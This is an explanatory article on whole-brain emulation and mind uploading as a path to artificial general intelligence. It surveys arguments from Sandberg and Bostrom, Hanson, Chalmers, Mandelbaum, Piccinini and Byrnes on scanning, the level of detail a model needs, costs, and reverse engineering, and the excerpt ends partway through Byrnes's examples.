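# Whole-brain emulation and mind uploading as a route to artificial general intelligence, and whether uploads would be limited to human ability

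## What an upload is, and three proposals for copying a mind

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of building a mind in a computer. Researchers would record a brain's structure in enough detail to build a software model that behaves as the brain does, and for the same internal reasons. A model of a particular person's brain that keeps that person's memories and character is called an upload, and the process is popularly known as "mind uploading". Nobody has emulated a whole human brain, or even a mouse's. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

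Neuroscientists would like a brain they can experiment on freely, clinicians would like a test bed for treatments, and some people hope for a backup of themselves. Brain emulation is of interest to artificial intelligence because a human brain already does what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to do. An AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can; older writers call it "strong" or "human-level" AI, as opposed to "narrow" AI built for one kind of task. That range is broad; in a 2006 lecture, printed as Kurzweil (2007), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil remarked that human musical intelligence alone runs from that of a man whistling to that of Mozart.

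A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other neurons through branching fibers called dendrites. When it fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down another fiber called the axon. The axon meets other cells at synapses, junctions where one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. They differ in strength, and experience changes their strengths according to plasticity rules, which make learning and new memories possible. A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. This wiring diagram alone does not show how often each cell fires or how strongly each connection acts.

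### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. Suppose a programmer wants to bring a 1990s console game to a laptop. She could watch people play it and write a new program that looks and plays the same. Or she could write an emulator, a program that carries out each operation of the console's processor and memory in software, and run the original game on it unaltered. The remake will match what she saw of the original, but it will lack a hidden level that nobody showed her. The emulator will reproduce that level, and the original's bugs, even if she has never seen the game. To write the emulator, she must know the console thoroughly but doesn't need to know anything about the game.

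The emulator does not model the voltages in the console's transistors, because the game depends only on the bits those voltages stand for. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, make this point about computer emulators in general, but add that emulating an analog video effect might require a detailed model of the electronics. How much detail is enough depends on what one wants to preserve, and nobody yet knows how much is enough for the brain.

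Zanichelli and colleagues take over Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction and sharpen it. A model is a *simulation* if, given the same inputs and starting conditions, it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes that produced them. It is an *emulation* if it matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Sandberg and Bostrom also put this formally. Let a system have an internal state x(t), which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under inputs I, and which yields an output O by a rule g:

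x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if, starting in nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

Under a strict reading of this definition, no brain could be emulated. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and a network of as few as three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A copy that met this standard would do things the original person might well have done, but it would not predict what that person actually does next week.

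As an example of a simulation, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a large language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either find the memory trace or report that there was none. They set a correspondingly high standard for emulations, grading models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, chemical modulation and time resolution. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons. A model can meet that threshold and still match the living brain poorly, because fidelity is measured separately.

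An emulation of a human brain also need not be an upload. In Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking of success criteria, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behavior and learning capacity but doesn't reproduce a particular person. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and retains most of its memories and skills. The generic kind would already be an AGI. The individual kind adds a person's past, which matters a good deal to that person but perhaps little to anyone who only wants a capable machine.

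### Three proposals

Scanning is one of three ways in which people have proposed to get from a human mind to a mind in a computer.

| | Scan and copy a brain | Work out the brain's principles | Reconstruct a person from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the builders copy | Neurons, their connections and their states | The methods by which the brain learns, perceives and reasons | What a person wrote, said and did |
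| What they must understand | How the small parts behave and affect each other | How the whole system produces intelligence | How people in general think and talk, but little about this person's brain |
| What they get | A particular person, who is generally intelligent because the original was | A general intelligence that is nobody in particular | A likeness of a particular person |

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) compares scanning and copying a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as she understands the language it was written in. For a brain, the language would be how small units such as synapses and cells change state as others act on them. Given a good enough model of each unit, and a record of every unit and connection in one brain, the copy should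 respond to inputs as the original did, although its makers may not understand how the larger organization works.

Reverse engineering aims instead to learn the principles by which a brain region does its job. Once engineers have those principles, they can discard the particular brain. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes this route to AI, with brain scanning as the source of evidence. A machine built this way would not have any person's childhood memories. Its designers could combine human pattern recognition with things computers already do well, such as exact recall and the rapid sharing of skills between machines.

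Hanson and Kurzweil also disagree about how much one must understand a brain to know what to copy. Hanson's scenario assumes that understanding intelligence may be among the hardest design problems, so copying could succeed first. Kurzweil calls it "very unrealistic" to copy each structure methodically with no overall idea of how the system works, because one cannot copy a person atom by atom and must know which features matter. He therefore considers uploading the harder task, and expects human-level AI in 2029 and uploads only in the 2040s. Sandberg and Bostrom are closer to Hanson on this question, though they accept that some understanding of function is unavoidable.

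Reconstruction from records needs no brain scan. *Dualism Through Reductionism*, an undated essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes an early version. The owner wears a portable computer, perhaps like a pair of glasses, through the prime of life. It comes programmed with "the universals of human mentality" and the owner's genetic makeup. It watches and listens, learns to anticipate the owner's every move, and before long can fool friends on the telephone. When the owner dies, it takes over in a mechanical body. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) discusses a broader "reconstructive uploading", which may draw on brain scans as well as writings, recordings and the testimony of acquaintances. He thinks a superintelligent AI might accomplish a lot with such material.

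By the definitions above, a copy made from records alone is a simulation, unless the records are somehow enough to establish what went on inside the person's head. Its general ability would also come from the underlying system rather than from the person. For example, a language model trained on a diary can discuss chemistry even if the diarist never studied it, because the model learned chemistry from the rest of its training. The copy therefore has the limits of the underlying system, which may be higher or lower than the person's.

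A scanned copy seems different, and this has prompted what may be called the capacity argument: a human brain has limited capacity, and an upload is a copy of a human brain, so an upload can be no more intelligent than a human.

### Where the ideas came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of moving minds out of brains to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants between lives. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle the first careful technical analysis. Merkle thought a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connectivity was "only a few decades away".

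Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) brought a technical scenario to a wide audience. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from the book, describes a robot surgeon that measures the top few millimeters of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models them. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the program until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and goes a layer deeper, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer. Hanson (1994) considered how such copies would affect an economy and concluded that wages would fall as uploads multiplied. Kurzweil's 2005 book made reverse engineering central to a forecast for the century. The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, listed the technologies the scanning proposal would require and its testable assumptions.

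Moravec and Kurzweil used language close to that of the capacity argument, but they were describing the living brain. Moravec complained of "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain" when he considered transplanting a living brain into a robot body, and he offered uploading as the solution. Kurzweil called biological intelligence "effectively of fixed capacity", with room in each skull for about 100 trillion connections, and expected people to outgrow that limit by merging with machines.

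### Ability, consciousness and identity

Discussions of uploading often fail to separate three questions. Would the copy be as able as the original? Would it be conscious, in the sense that being the copy would feel like something? Would it be the same person, or only someone very similar?

Chalmers treats the last two as parts of one worry, whether he would survive the procedure. On consciousness, he distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that only living things can be conscious, from functionalists, who hold that the right causal organization is enough in any material. He sides with the functionalists. He argues that if a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial parts that did exactly the same job, the person's behavior would never change. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to either vanish when a single tiny part was replaced or fade slowly while the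 person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. The philosopher John Searle has argued instead that such replacement would gradually remove conscious experience.

Even if the functionalists are right, an upload might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed, so that "BioDave" and "DigiDave" both walk away. BioDave seems to be Dave and DigiDave a copy, and if so, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave during the scan would turn DigiDave into Dave. On the other hand, replacing the brain gradually over many months seems no more fatal than the ordinary turnover of matter in it, and one can imagine speeding up the replacement until it is instantaneous. Chalmers leans toward survival but admits that he is unsure. Professional philosophers were also divided in a 2009 survey he cites, which asked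 about teletransportation, a case that raises much the same problem. In that survey, 38 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person dies.

The following sections concern ability, and the other two questions can stay open because people who disagree about them mostly agree about what the copy would do. The replacement argument assumes that behavior stays the same throughout and concerns only what happens to experience. Moravec reports that people who regard a copy as an impostor often don't dispute that the transfer is possible or what its outward results would be. Hanson allows for doubt about whether an upload feels anything, but observes that it must act as if it does. An upload that proved theorems as well as the mathematician it was copied from would be just as useful a mathematician if it were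 unconscious, or if it were one of ten identical copies, none of which was her.

Chalmers grants that someone who knew everything about a system's physical structure might be able to tell whether it is intelligent but still not know whether it is conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly hold that an emulation good enough to do a human job requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, whereas a conscious one requires assuming that the same mental state can exist in different physical materials.

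One philosophical dispute does bear on an upload's ability. If some part of thinking depends on a process that no computer can calculate, an exact functional copy is impossible, and the upload might fail at tasks the original could manage. Anyone could detect that failure by testing the upload's performance.

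## Copying a brain cell by cell without understanding it

The case for emulation as a route to AGI starts from the fact that the human brain is a physical object and is generally intelligent. Someone designing a mind from scratch cannot know beforehand that the design will work, but someone copying a brain knows that the original works. This looked like a large advantage in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation has a well-defined goal, while AI researchers had no clear way to tell how far they were from success. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the aim as "copying biological intelligence (without necessarily understanding it)".

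### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the case as a formal argument. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "emulation" a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behavior. In outline:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
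3. An emulation of it would be an AI.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI will exist before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to fit that definition, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued in 1961, however, that human minds surpass any machine. He appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that no consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth.

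Chalmers argues that people could emulate the brain because a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes. In principle, then, one could imitate any machine by imitating its smallest parts. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that both still allow the brain to be some other kind of mechanism. Penrose, for instance, thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could still build an artificial device that uses the same processes. That device would still be an AI, but not a program that an ordinary computer could run.

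An emulation would be an AI almost by definition, since a system that behaves roughly as people do will solve roughly the problems they solve. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that such a system might still have no mind and no real intelligence. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does or is disposed to do.

The weakest point in the argument is the claim that people will be able to emulate the brain. Simulating every atom might be possible in principle but never in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that even if everything the brain does is computable, the computation may not be feasible. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect that a much less detailed copy would be enough.

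### Why a cell's job may be simpler than the cell

Hanson offers such a reason in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that every route to AGI requires engineers to understand something well enough to build a working replacement for it. Ordinary AI research needs a replacement for nearly everything useful a whole brain does. Emulation needs one only for what brain cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. Cells also have machinery for reproducing and defending themselves, which the model can omit.

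In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Scientific American, Hanson said that emulating a brain would require cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. He expects the difficulty of the rest to depend on how complex the cell models are, because simpler models need less detailed scans and smaller computers.

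Hanson points out that the relevant comparison is between the best available models of a cell and of a brain, even though a cell itself may seem obviously simpler than a brain made of billions of them. Intelligence might have a simple design that evolution never found, while the design evolution did find might depend on intricate cells that no model can simplify. In that case, engineers would find a substitute for the brain before they found one for its cells. Hanson bet against this because the brain cells that researchers had managed to emulate, in the early stages of sight and hearing, seemed to do something fairly simple, and AI systems had mastered only a small range of human tasks.

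Large language models now do a wide range of human tasks, and Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that their architecture differs from the brain's. This weakens Hanson's forecast about which route is easier, but his claim that cells have a simple job could still be true.

He defended that claim in an exchange with the writer Tim Lee in January 2011. Lee had argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed the second one to a specification that states which details matter. Because a brain has no specification, Lee said, modelers would have to guess what to leave out. Their small errors would grow, as errors do in a weather forecast, until the model no longer behaved like the brain.

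In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson replied that evolution is also a designer, and that it shaped brains to process signals. Any signal processor has vastly more physical degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts can vary) than signals. It has to shield those signals from nearly everything else going on inside it so that its outputs depend reliably on its inputs. The weather has no such shielding because it doesn't process signals. Since brains do have it, a modeler needs to find only a brain's internal signals and the rule by which each part turns inputs into outputs.

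As evidence, Hanson cites the 200,000 people who by then had artificial ears, which leave out most of the physics of a real ear but still let their users hear. He also points out that people can do most jobs with moderate amounts of drugs in their blood, even drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal each other. He claims only that emulations could replace people in most of the economy, and one that performed like a mildly drugged worker would be good enough for that.

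Artificial ears are weaker evidence than he suggests. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in a chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem*, edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito (2021), points out that such devices approximate generic and mostly peripheral functions. A living brain still has to interpret the artificial ear's signals, and the cells that do this may have a more complicated job.

Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, objected that Hanson had changed his position from porting a brain blindly, which requires no understanding, to finding its key signals, which requires a good deal. Lee added that knowledge of the parts doesn't always make the whole predictable, and gave protein folding as an example. (Programs now predict most protein structures well, but they do so by learning from known examples instead of simulating how the chain folds.) Hanson answered that he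 needed a decent model of each type of cell but no understanding above that level. He said that proteins did not evolve to process signals, so we shouldn't expect a simplified description of them to work.

A critic at Econlib (2012) dismissed Hanson's "standard theories of minds as signal processors" as "eccentric tautologies". That would be fair if "signal processing" meant only "whatever brains do", but Hanson also claims that a cell shields its signals from most of its own chemistry. This claim could be false, and experiments can test it by showing which chemicals affect a cell's signals, and in which cells.

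### How fine the copy must be

Sandberg and Bostrom treat the same issue more generally. A system has *scale separation* if its large-scale behavior doesn't depend on the details at some much smaller scale. For example, one can predict how the light in a laser builds up and fades without following the atoms. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so a prediction has to include everything down to the smallest scale. If the brain has scale separation at some level, a model that is accurate at that level will also get the higher levels right, including thought, even if nobody can explain how thought arises. If it has none, they say, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

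Their roadmap ranks possible emulations by level of detail, adapting a scheme that John Fiala proposed at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 onward, each level adds detail to the one before.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Abstract information processing, or whole brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | The spikes of individual neurons and the changing state of each synapse |
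| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane) in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7–9 | Proteins and gene activity, the states of protein complexes, and where in the cell they are |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, and finally quantum interactions |

At the top of the table, modelers need little data and only modest computers, but they must understand what each brain region computes. At the bottom, they can rely on well-established physics but need enormous, perhaps unattainable, amounts of data and computing power. The approach works only if there is a level in the middle where researchers can both understand the parts and feasibly simulate them.

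In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put that level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, and that a full account of what ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take level 6 or lower. The group was small and already interested in emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central open question.

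Sandberg and Bostrom also informally judged how likely various complications were. They thought an emulation would very likely need to include undiscovered neurotransmitters, but expected these to be easy to add once known. They thought it somewhat likely that an emulation would need to track chemicals drifting through the space between cells, which is harder, and possible that it would need to model glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell. Most or all of the scanning methods they considered would fail if the brain computes with quantum effects, or if what matters is its activity at the moment of the scan rather than its lasting structure. They rated both very unlikely.

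### From tissue to a running model

Scanning a living brain at the necessary resolution looks very hard, so most proposals start with a dead one. Gradually replacing neurons in a living patient would avoid this, but Piccinini calculates that replacing one per second would take more than 3,000 years.

Technicians first preserve the tissue, with chemicals or by freezing, so that its fine structure doesn't decay. Preservation must also keep whatever chemistry the later steps need. The technicians then embed the tissue in plastic for slicing. The plastic has to penetrate and harden evenly, or the knife will not cut smoothly.

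The next step is to make the smallest connections visible. The thinnest axons, and the narrow necks that attach many synapses to their dendrites, are about 50 nanometers wide or less (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter). The workshop participants therefore settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 nanometers within each slice, with slices 50 nanometers thick. At that resolution a human brain yields more than 10²¹ volume elements, or voxels. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details less than about 200 nanometers apart, so researchers have mostly used electron microscopes.

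In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a microscope that destroyed each layer after imaging it would need about 2,000 years to image 10 cubic millimeters of brain tissue. A prototype machine at Harvard shaved ultrathin sections from a rotating block and collected them on a long tape. Technicians could stain those sections for faster imaging, which cut the estimate to about 200 years. They could also return to any section later, so a team that wanted only one circuit could survey the tape coarsely, image finely along the neurons it was following, and finish in months.

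For a whole human brain, they very tentatively imagined using 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each, which companies were still developing. If only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution, the imaging would take just under four years. Slicing the brain would take another three and a half years on 1,000 machines, each ten times faster than the prototype.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve its fine structure. Technicians infuse the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in diapers and let it swell. At twentyfold expansion, structures 10 nanometers apart end up 200 nanometers apart, just far enough for the microscope to separate them. Technicians can also wash the tissue with dyes that attach to particular proteins. Schons considers this a major advantage over electron microscopes, which produce only grayscale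 images that make it hard to tell types of neurons apart.

Software then traces each neuron from image to image and reconstructs its shape. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors. Around the time of the roadmap, people did most of the tracing by hand and needed one to two hours per cubic micrometer, of which a human brain contains more than a quadrillion. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometers an hour and reduces the human work about 80-fold. Google trained it on thousands of verified neurons, and it rejects proposed joins that would produce a biologically implausible shape. To make tracing easier, the nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies then stain in a distinctive color, so that software can match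 two fragments of a neuron even when it can't trace the connection between them.

At this point the researchers have the shapes of the neurons and a list of their connections. To run the model, they also need numbers for each neuron's properties, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how fast the cell recovers after firing. Even a single model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers, and a detailed one can have millions. The best way to set them is to adjust them until the model fires as the real neurons did, preferably in recordings of the same brain while it was alive.

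Such recordings fall far short of what a large brain requires. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, optical methods record about one million of 70 million neurons, too slowly to catch every spike. Even good recordings may not determine the correct settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers therefore also have to stimulate or silence chosen cells and see what changes.

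To emulate a human brain, modelers would have to infer most of what its cells do from their anatomy and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved challenge, and copying a brain while understanding only its parts depends on solving it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing whether it is possible by scanning neural tissue whose behavior scientists already know and trying to recover that behavior from the images.

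A computer can then run the model, updating every neuron in small steps of time. The model also needs a body, either simulated or robotic. Software has to turn light and sound into signals for the model's sensory neurons, and the activity of its motor neurons into movement. If the model behaves differently from the animal, the researchers know they have missed something. The roadmap also includes a test of memory, in which researchers train a snail or an insect before scanning it and check whether the emulation still shows the trained response.

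### What a brain map would cost

The estimates below are in US dollars. The figures from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, come from a study of what it would take to map a mouse brain. Schons describes that study in his essay and adds his own estimates.

| Project | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging a whole mouse brain | $200–300 million | Wellcome Trust, 2023 |
| Proofreading the resulting map | $7–21 billion | Wellcome Trust, 2023 |
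| First mouse connectome, with proofreading almost fully automated | Low hundreds of millions | Schons, extrapolating from recent methods |
| First human connectome | About $100 billion | Schons, scaling up about 1,000-fold from the mouse |
| First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | Schons, rough personal estimate |
| First human emulation | Tens of billions | Schons, rough personal estimate |

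The Wellcome study assumed 20 electron microscopes running for about five years and producing about 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading would account for more than 95 percent of the cost. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has many more branches, takes 40 hours or more. The Wellcome figure works out to between $100 and $300 for each of 70 million neurons. Schons puts the present cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, so the study presumably already assumed some improvement.

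Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm *C. elegans*, the first animal with a complete connectome, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. These figures are a poor guide to the cost for humans, because both come from small animals with small neurons. Mapping a whole brain for around $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. The US National Institutes of Health began a program in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

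The human figures deserve little weight. Schons says his cost estimates for complete emulations could easily be ten times too low, and they apply only if someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. He also puts the cost of a human emulation at tens of billions of dollars, which is less than his estimate for a human connectome alone. He based the connectome estimate on current equipment prices, so the emulation estimate probably assumes that prices will fall. Even for the mouse connectome, he gives $100 million in one place and the low hundreds of millions in another.

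He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals to get enough of it.

### Mandelbaum's objection: the wiring leaves too much out

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that a connectome omits much of what makes a mind work. Neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons respond to their inputs, and they can switch an entire circuit on or off without changing its connections. They act on every neuron and synapse of *C. elegans*, and Mandelbaum thinks it reasonable to expect that they play an even greater role in people. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behavior and don't appear in a connectome. Drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome.

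Hanson and Mandelbaum both cite the effects of drugs to make opposing points. They can both be right, because a brain may function tolerably across a range of chemical conditions and still change dramatically when its chemistry shifts far enough. An emulator would then have to include the neuromodulators, but could perhaps model them roughly.

Mandelbaum thinks that advocates who admit this face a dilemma between two views. One is the biological theory of consciousness, which Block defends and which implies that uploads would lack conscious experience. The other is what Mandelbaum calls "subneural functionalism", the view that the functions that make up a mind lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps in its chemistry. If that view is right, copyists would have to know and record far more, and emulation would lose its main attraction, which was that it required little understanding of the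 brain. If they had to copy every molecule, Mandelbaum considers the project unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

Sandberg and Bostrom can accept much of this, because they never proposed to run a wiring diagram alone, and their level 5 already includes modulation. There are also many levels of detail between a neuron and a molecule. A scientist can know how dopamine changes the firing of a particular type of cell without knowing how people reason, so adding chemical detail need not require understanding the whole brain. It does make emulation more demanding, and nobody knows by how much. Schons mentions that modelers may need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

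Mandelbaum also addresses people who want intelligent workers and don't care whether they are conscious. He suggests that wanting something is partly feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no motivation and do nothing. On many theories, a creature without desires cannot have beliefs either, and its owners would be left with "giant calculators" that they neither understood nor knew how to control.

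The best reply to Mandelbaum's argument separates what a motive feels like from what it does. Whatever hunger or curiosity feels like, certain cells and chemicals cause a hungry or curious person to act. An emulation that reproduces those causes will act in the same way, and by Chalmers's behavioral measure it will be just as intelligent. It would act this way even if we refused to call its motives "desires". If it sat idle, its makers would have reason to look for a missing mechanism. Mandelbaum's argument is much stronger against an upload built from wiring alone, which might well lack the mechanisms that produce motivation.

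### Piccinini's objection: no copy will be precise enough

Piccinini examines the hope of digital immortality, so he sets a higher standard than general intelligence. He asks whether a simulation could be "precisely functionally equivalent" to one person's brain, including that person's emotions, quirks and how they would change over time. He lists eight obstacles and concludes that this will probably never be feasible.

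Freezing a brain stops its activity, and one cannot work out how its circuits behaved from the wiring alone. Eve Marder and her collaborators demonstrated this in a cluster of 30 neurons in crustaceans. The wiring is the same from animal to animal, but the activity varies widely, and the same circuit can do different jobs depending on its neuromodulators. Measurement errors are another problem, since even a scan that was 99.99 percent accurate would get ten million neurons and tens of billions of connections wrong.

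The model would also introduce errors, because modelers simplify their equations to keep them manageable and computers solve those equations only approximately. Chaos would amplify these errors, making the simulation diverge from the original brain. Piccinini adds that computing power is finite and will not keep growing as it has.

Much of this matters less if the aim is an AGI. Two copies of the same living brain would also diverge, but they would be equally intelligent. Marder's finding even helps the builder of a generic emulation because, as Piccinini acknowledges, some of the variation between animals makes little difference to how well the circuit works. The builder can therefore use any set of properties that works, instead of recovering the set one individual had. Finding such a set could still be difficult, since the circuit only works if neuromodulation stays within certain limits.

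If one connection in 10,000 is measured wrongly at random, the brain may be robust enough to tolerate the damage. A mistaken rule for one type of cell is more dangerous, because the model will apply it to every cell of that type.

Piccinini also doubts that a simulation would be conscious, even if the mind is a kind of computation. He argues that an ordinary computer running a brain model would represent the brain's computations without performing them, much as describing a process differs from carrying it out. He thinks hardware that mimicked neural circuits might do better. Even if he is right, the upload's answers could be just as good.

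Piccinini's objection to what he calls "brute force" is harder to meet. The brute-force plan is to measure every neuron and connection, simulate them all, and wait for intelligence to appear. Piccinini argues that simulation rarely works like that, because researchers have to know which features of a system produce the thing they want to reproduce before they know what to measure. Scientists know especially little about how neurons produce the abilities that only people have, such as language, because they can't ethically perform on people the experiments they perform on rats and monkeys.

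Sandberg and Bostrom would start with small neural systems. Researchers would emulate a piece of tissue at several levels of detail, compare each version with the real tissue, and keep the coarsest one that works. They could learn which features of cells matter without a theory of thought, and then move on to larger brains. But tests on snails and mice could not show whether they had included everything that language requires. If human neurons differ from a mouse's in some way that language depends on, the researchers might not find out until they had built a human emulation that could not talk.

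## Working out the brain's principles and building from them

If a team built a human emulation that could not talk, they would be stuck, because they would not know what its parts were for. People who favor reverse engineering want to learn that first. With a theory of how the brain handles language, a modeler could work out which mechanism the emulation was missing. She might no longer even need the scan, because she could use the theory to build a machine that talks.

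### Learning algorithms and what they have learned

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that nobody needs to understand most of the human brain, which has 100 trillion synapses and looks hopeless to understand. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post he last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume "learns from scratch". He means that at birth these parts help the organism no more often than chance would, and that they become useful only as they learn. Artificial neural networks that start with random settings and empty flash drives both learn from scratch in this sense.

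He puts the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the striatum and the cerebellum in this group. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth. In mice, for instance, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

Genes still contribute a good deal to the parts that learn. They supply the rules for changing connections and producing outputs, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. On this view, they don't supply the learned content, such as someone's knowledge of French or of her sister's face. That content may fill trillions of synapses even if the algorithm that acquired it is fairly compact.

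Byrnes also believes in "cortical uniformity", the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm, whether it handles vision, language or planning. The two ideas fit together, since one learning algorithm can learn to do very different jobs from different inputs. If both are right, a researcher who thoroughly understood one patch of cortex would be well on the way to understanding the rest.

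The evidence is unsettled. If the cortex is useless at birth, other parts of the brain must produce any useful behavior in a newborn. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. But newborns' behavior is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music can produce the same response. Older babies' behavior is also hard to interpret, because by three months a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes is not sure whether other neuroscientists would consider his view mainstream.

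### Two routes from a connectome to an upload

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) compares his plan for uploading with the one he associates with Hanson.

| Step | Without reverse engineering | With reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure a human connectome, with as much other data as possible | The same |
| 2 | Run many experiments on neurons and lab-grown brain tissue, to learn how each kind of neuron turns inputs into outputs | Work out how the human brain works |
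| 3 | Perhaps repeat (Byrnes is unsure of the details) | Use that understanding to see what the scan missed, then go back and measure it |
| 4 | Run the upload | Run the upload |

The two routes would produce very different programs. Hanson's would be a gigantic list of neurons, giving each one's properties, the neurons it connects to and the type of each synapse. Byrnes's would look like unusually complicated machine-learning software, with readable algorithms and variables that have names like "value function" and "immune system status". The person would be stored in attached databases, as huge, unreadable tables of numbers filled in from the scan. The builders on Byrnes's route would therefore need to understand how people learn and think, but not what this person knows.

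Both sides want the connectome, which Byrnes expects to be the hard, slow and expensive part. But his third step may be harder than it seems. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that because scanning destroys the brain, a team that later finds it recorded the wrong things cannot scan the same brain again. Anyone who wants to upload a particular person therefore has a reason to work out how brains function before scanning that person's.

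### Milk, nausea and a backward neuron

In one of Byrnes's eight examples, certain cells in a mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes while she suckles her young. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes her milk flow. Anyone who knows this can model it in one line: during suckling, release a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes.

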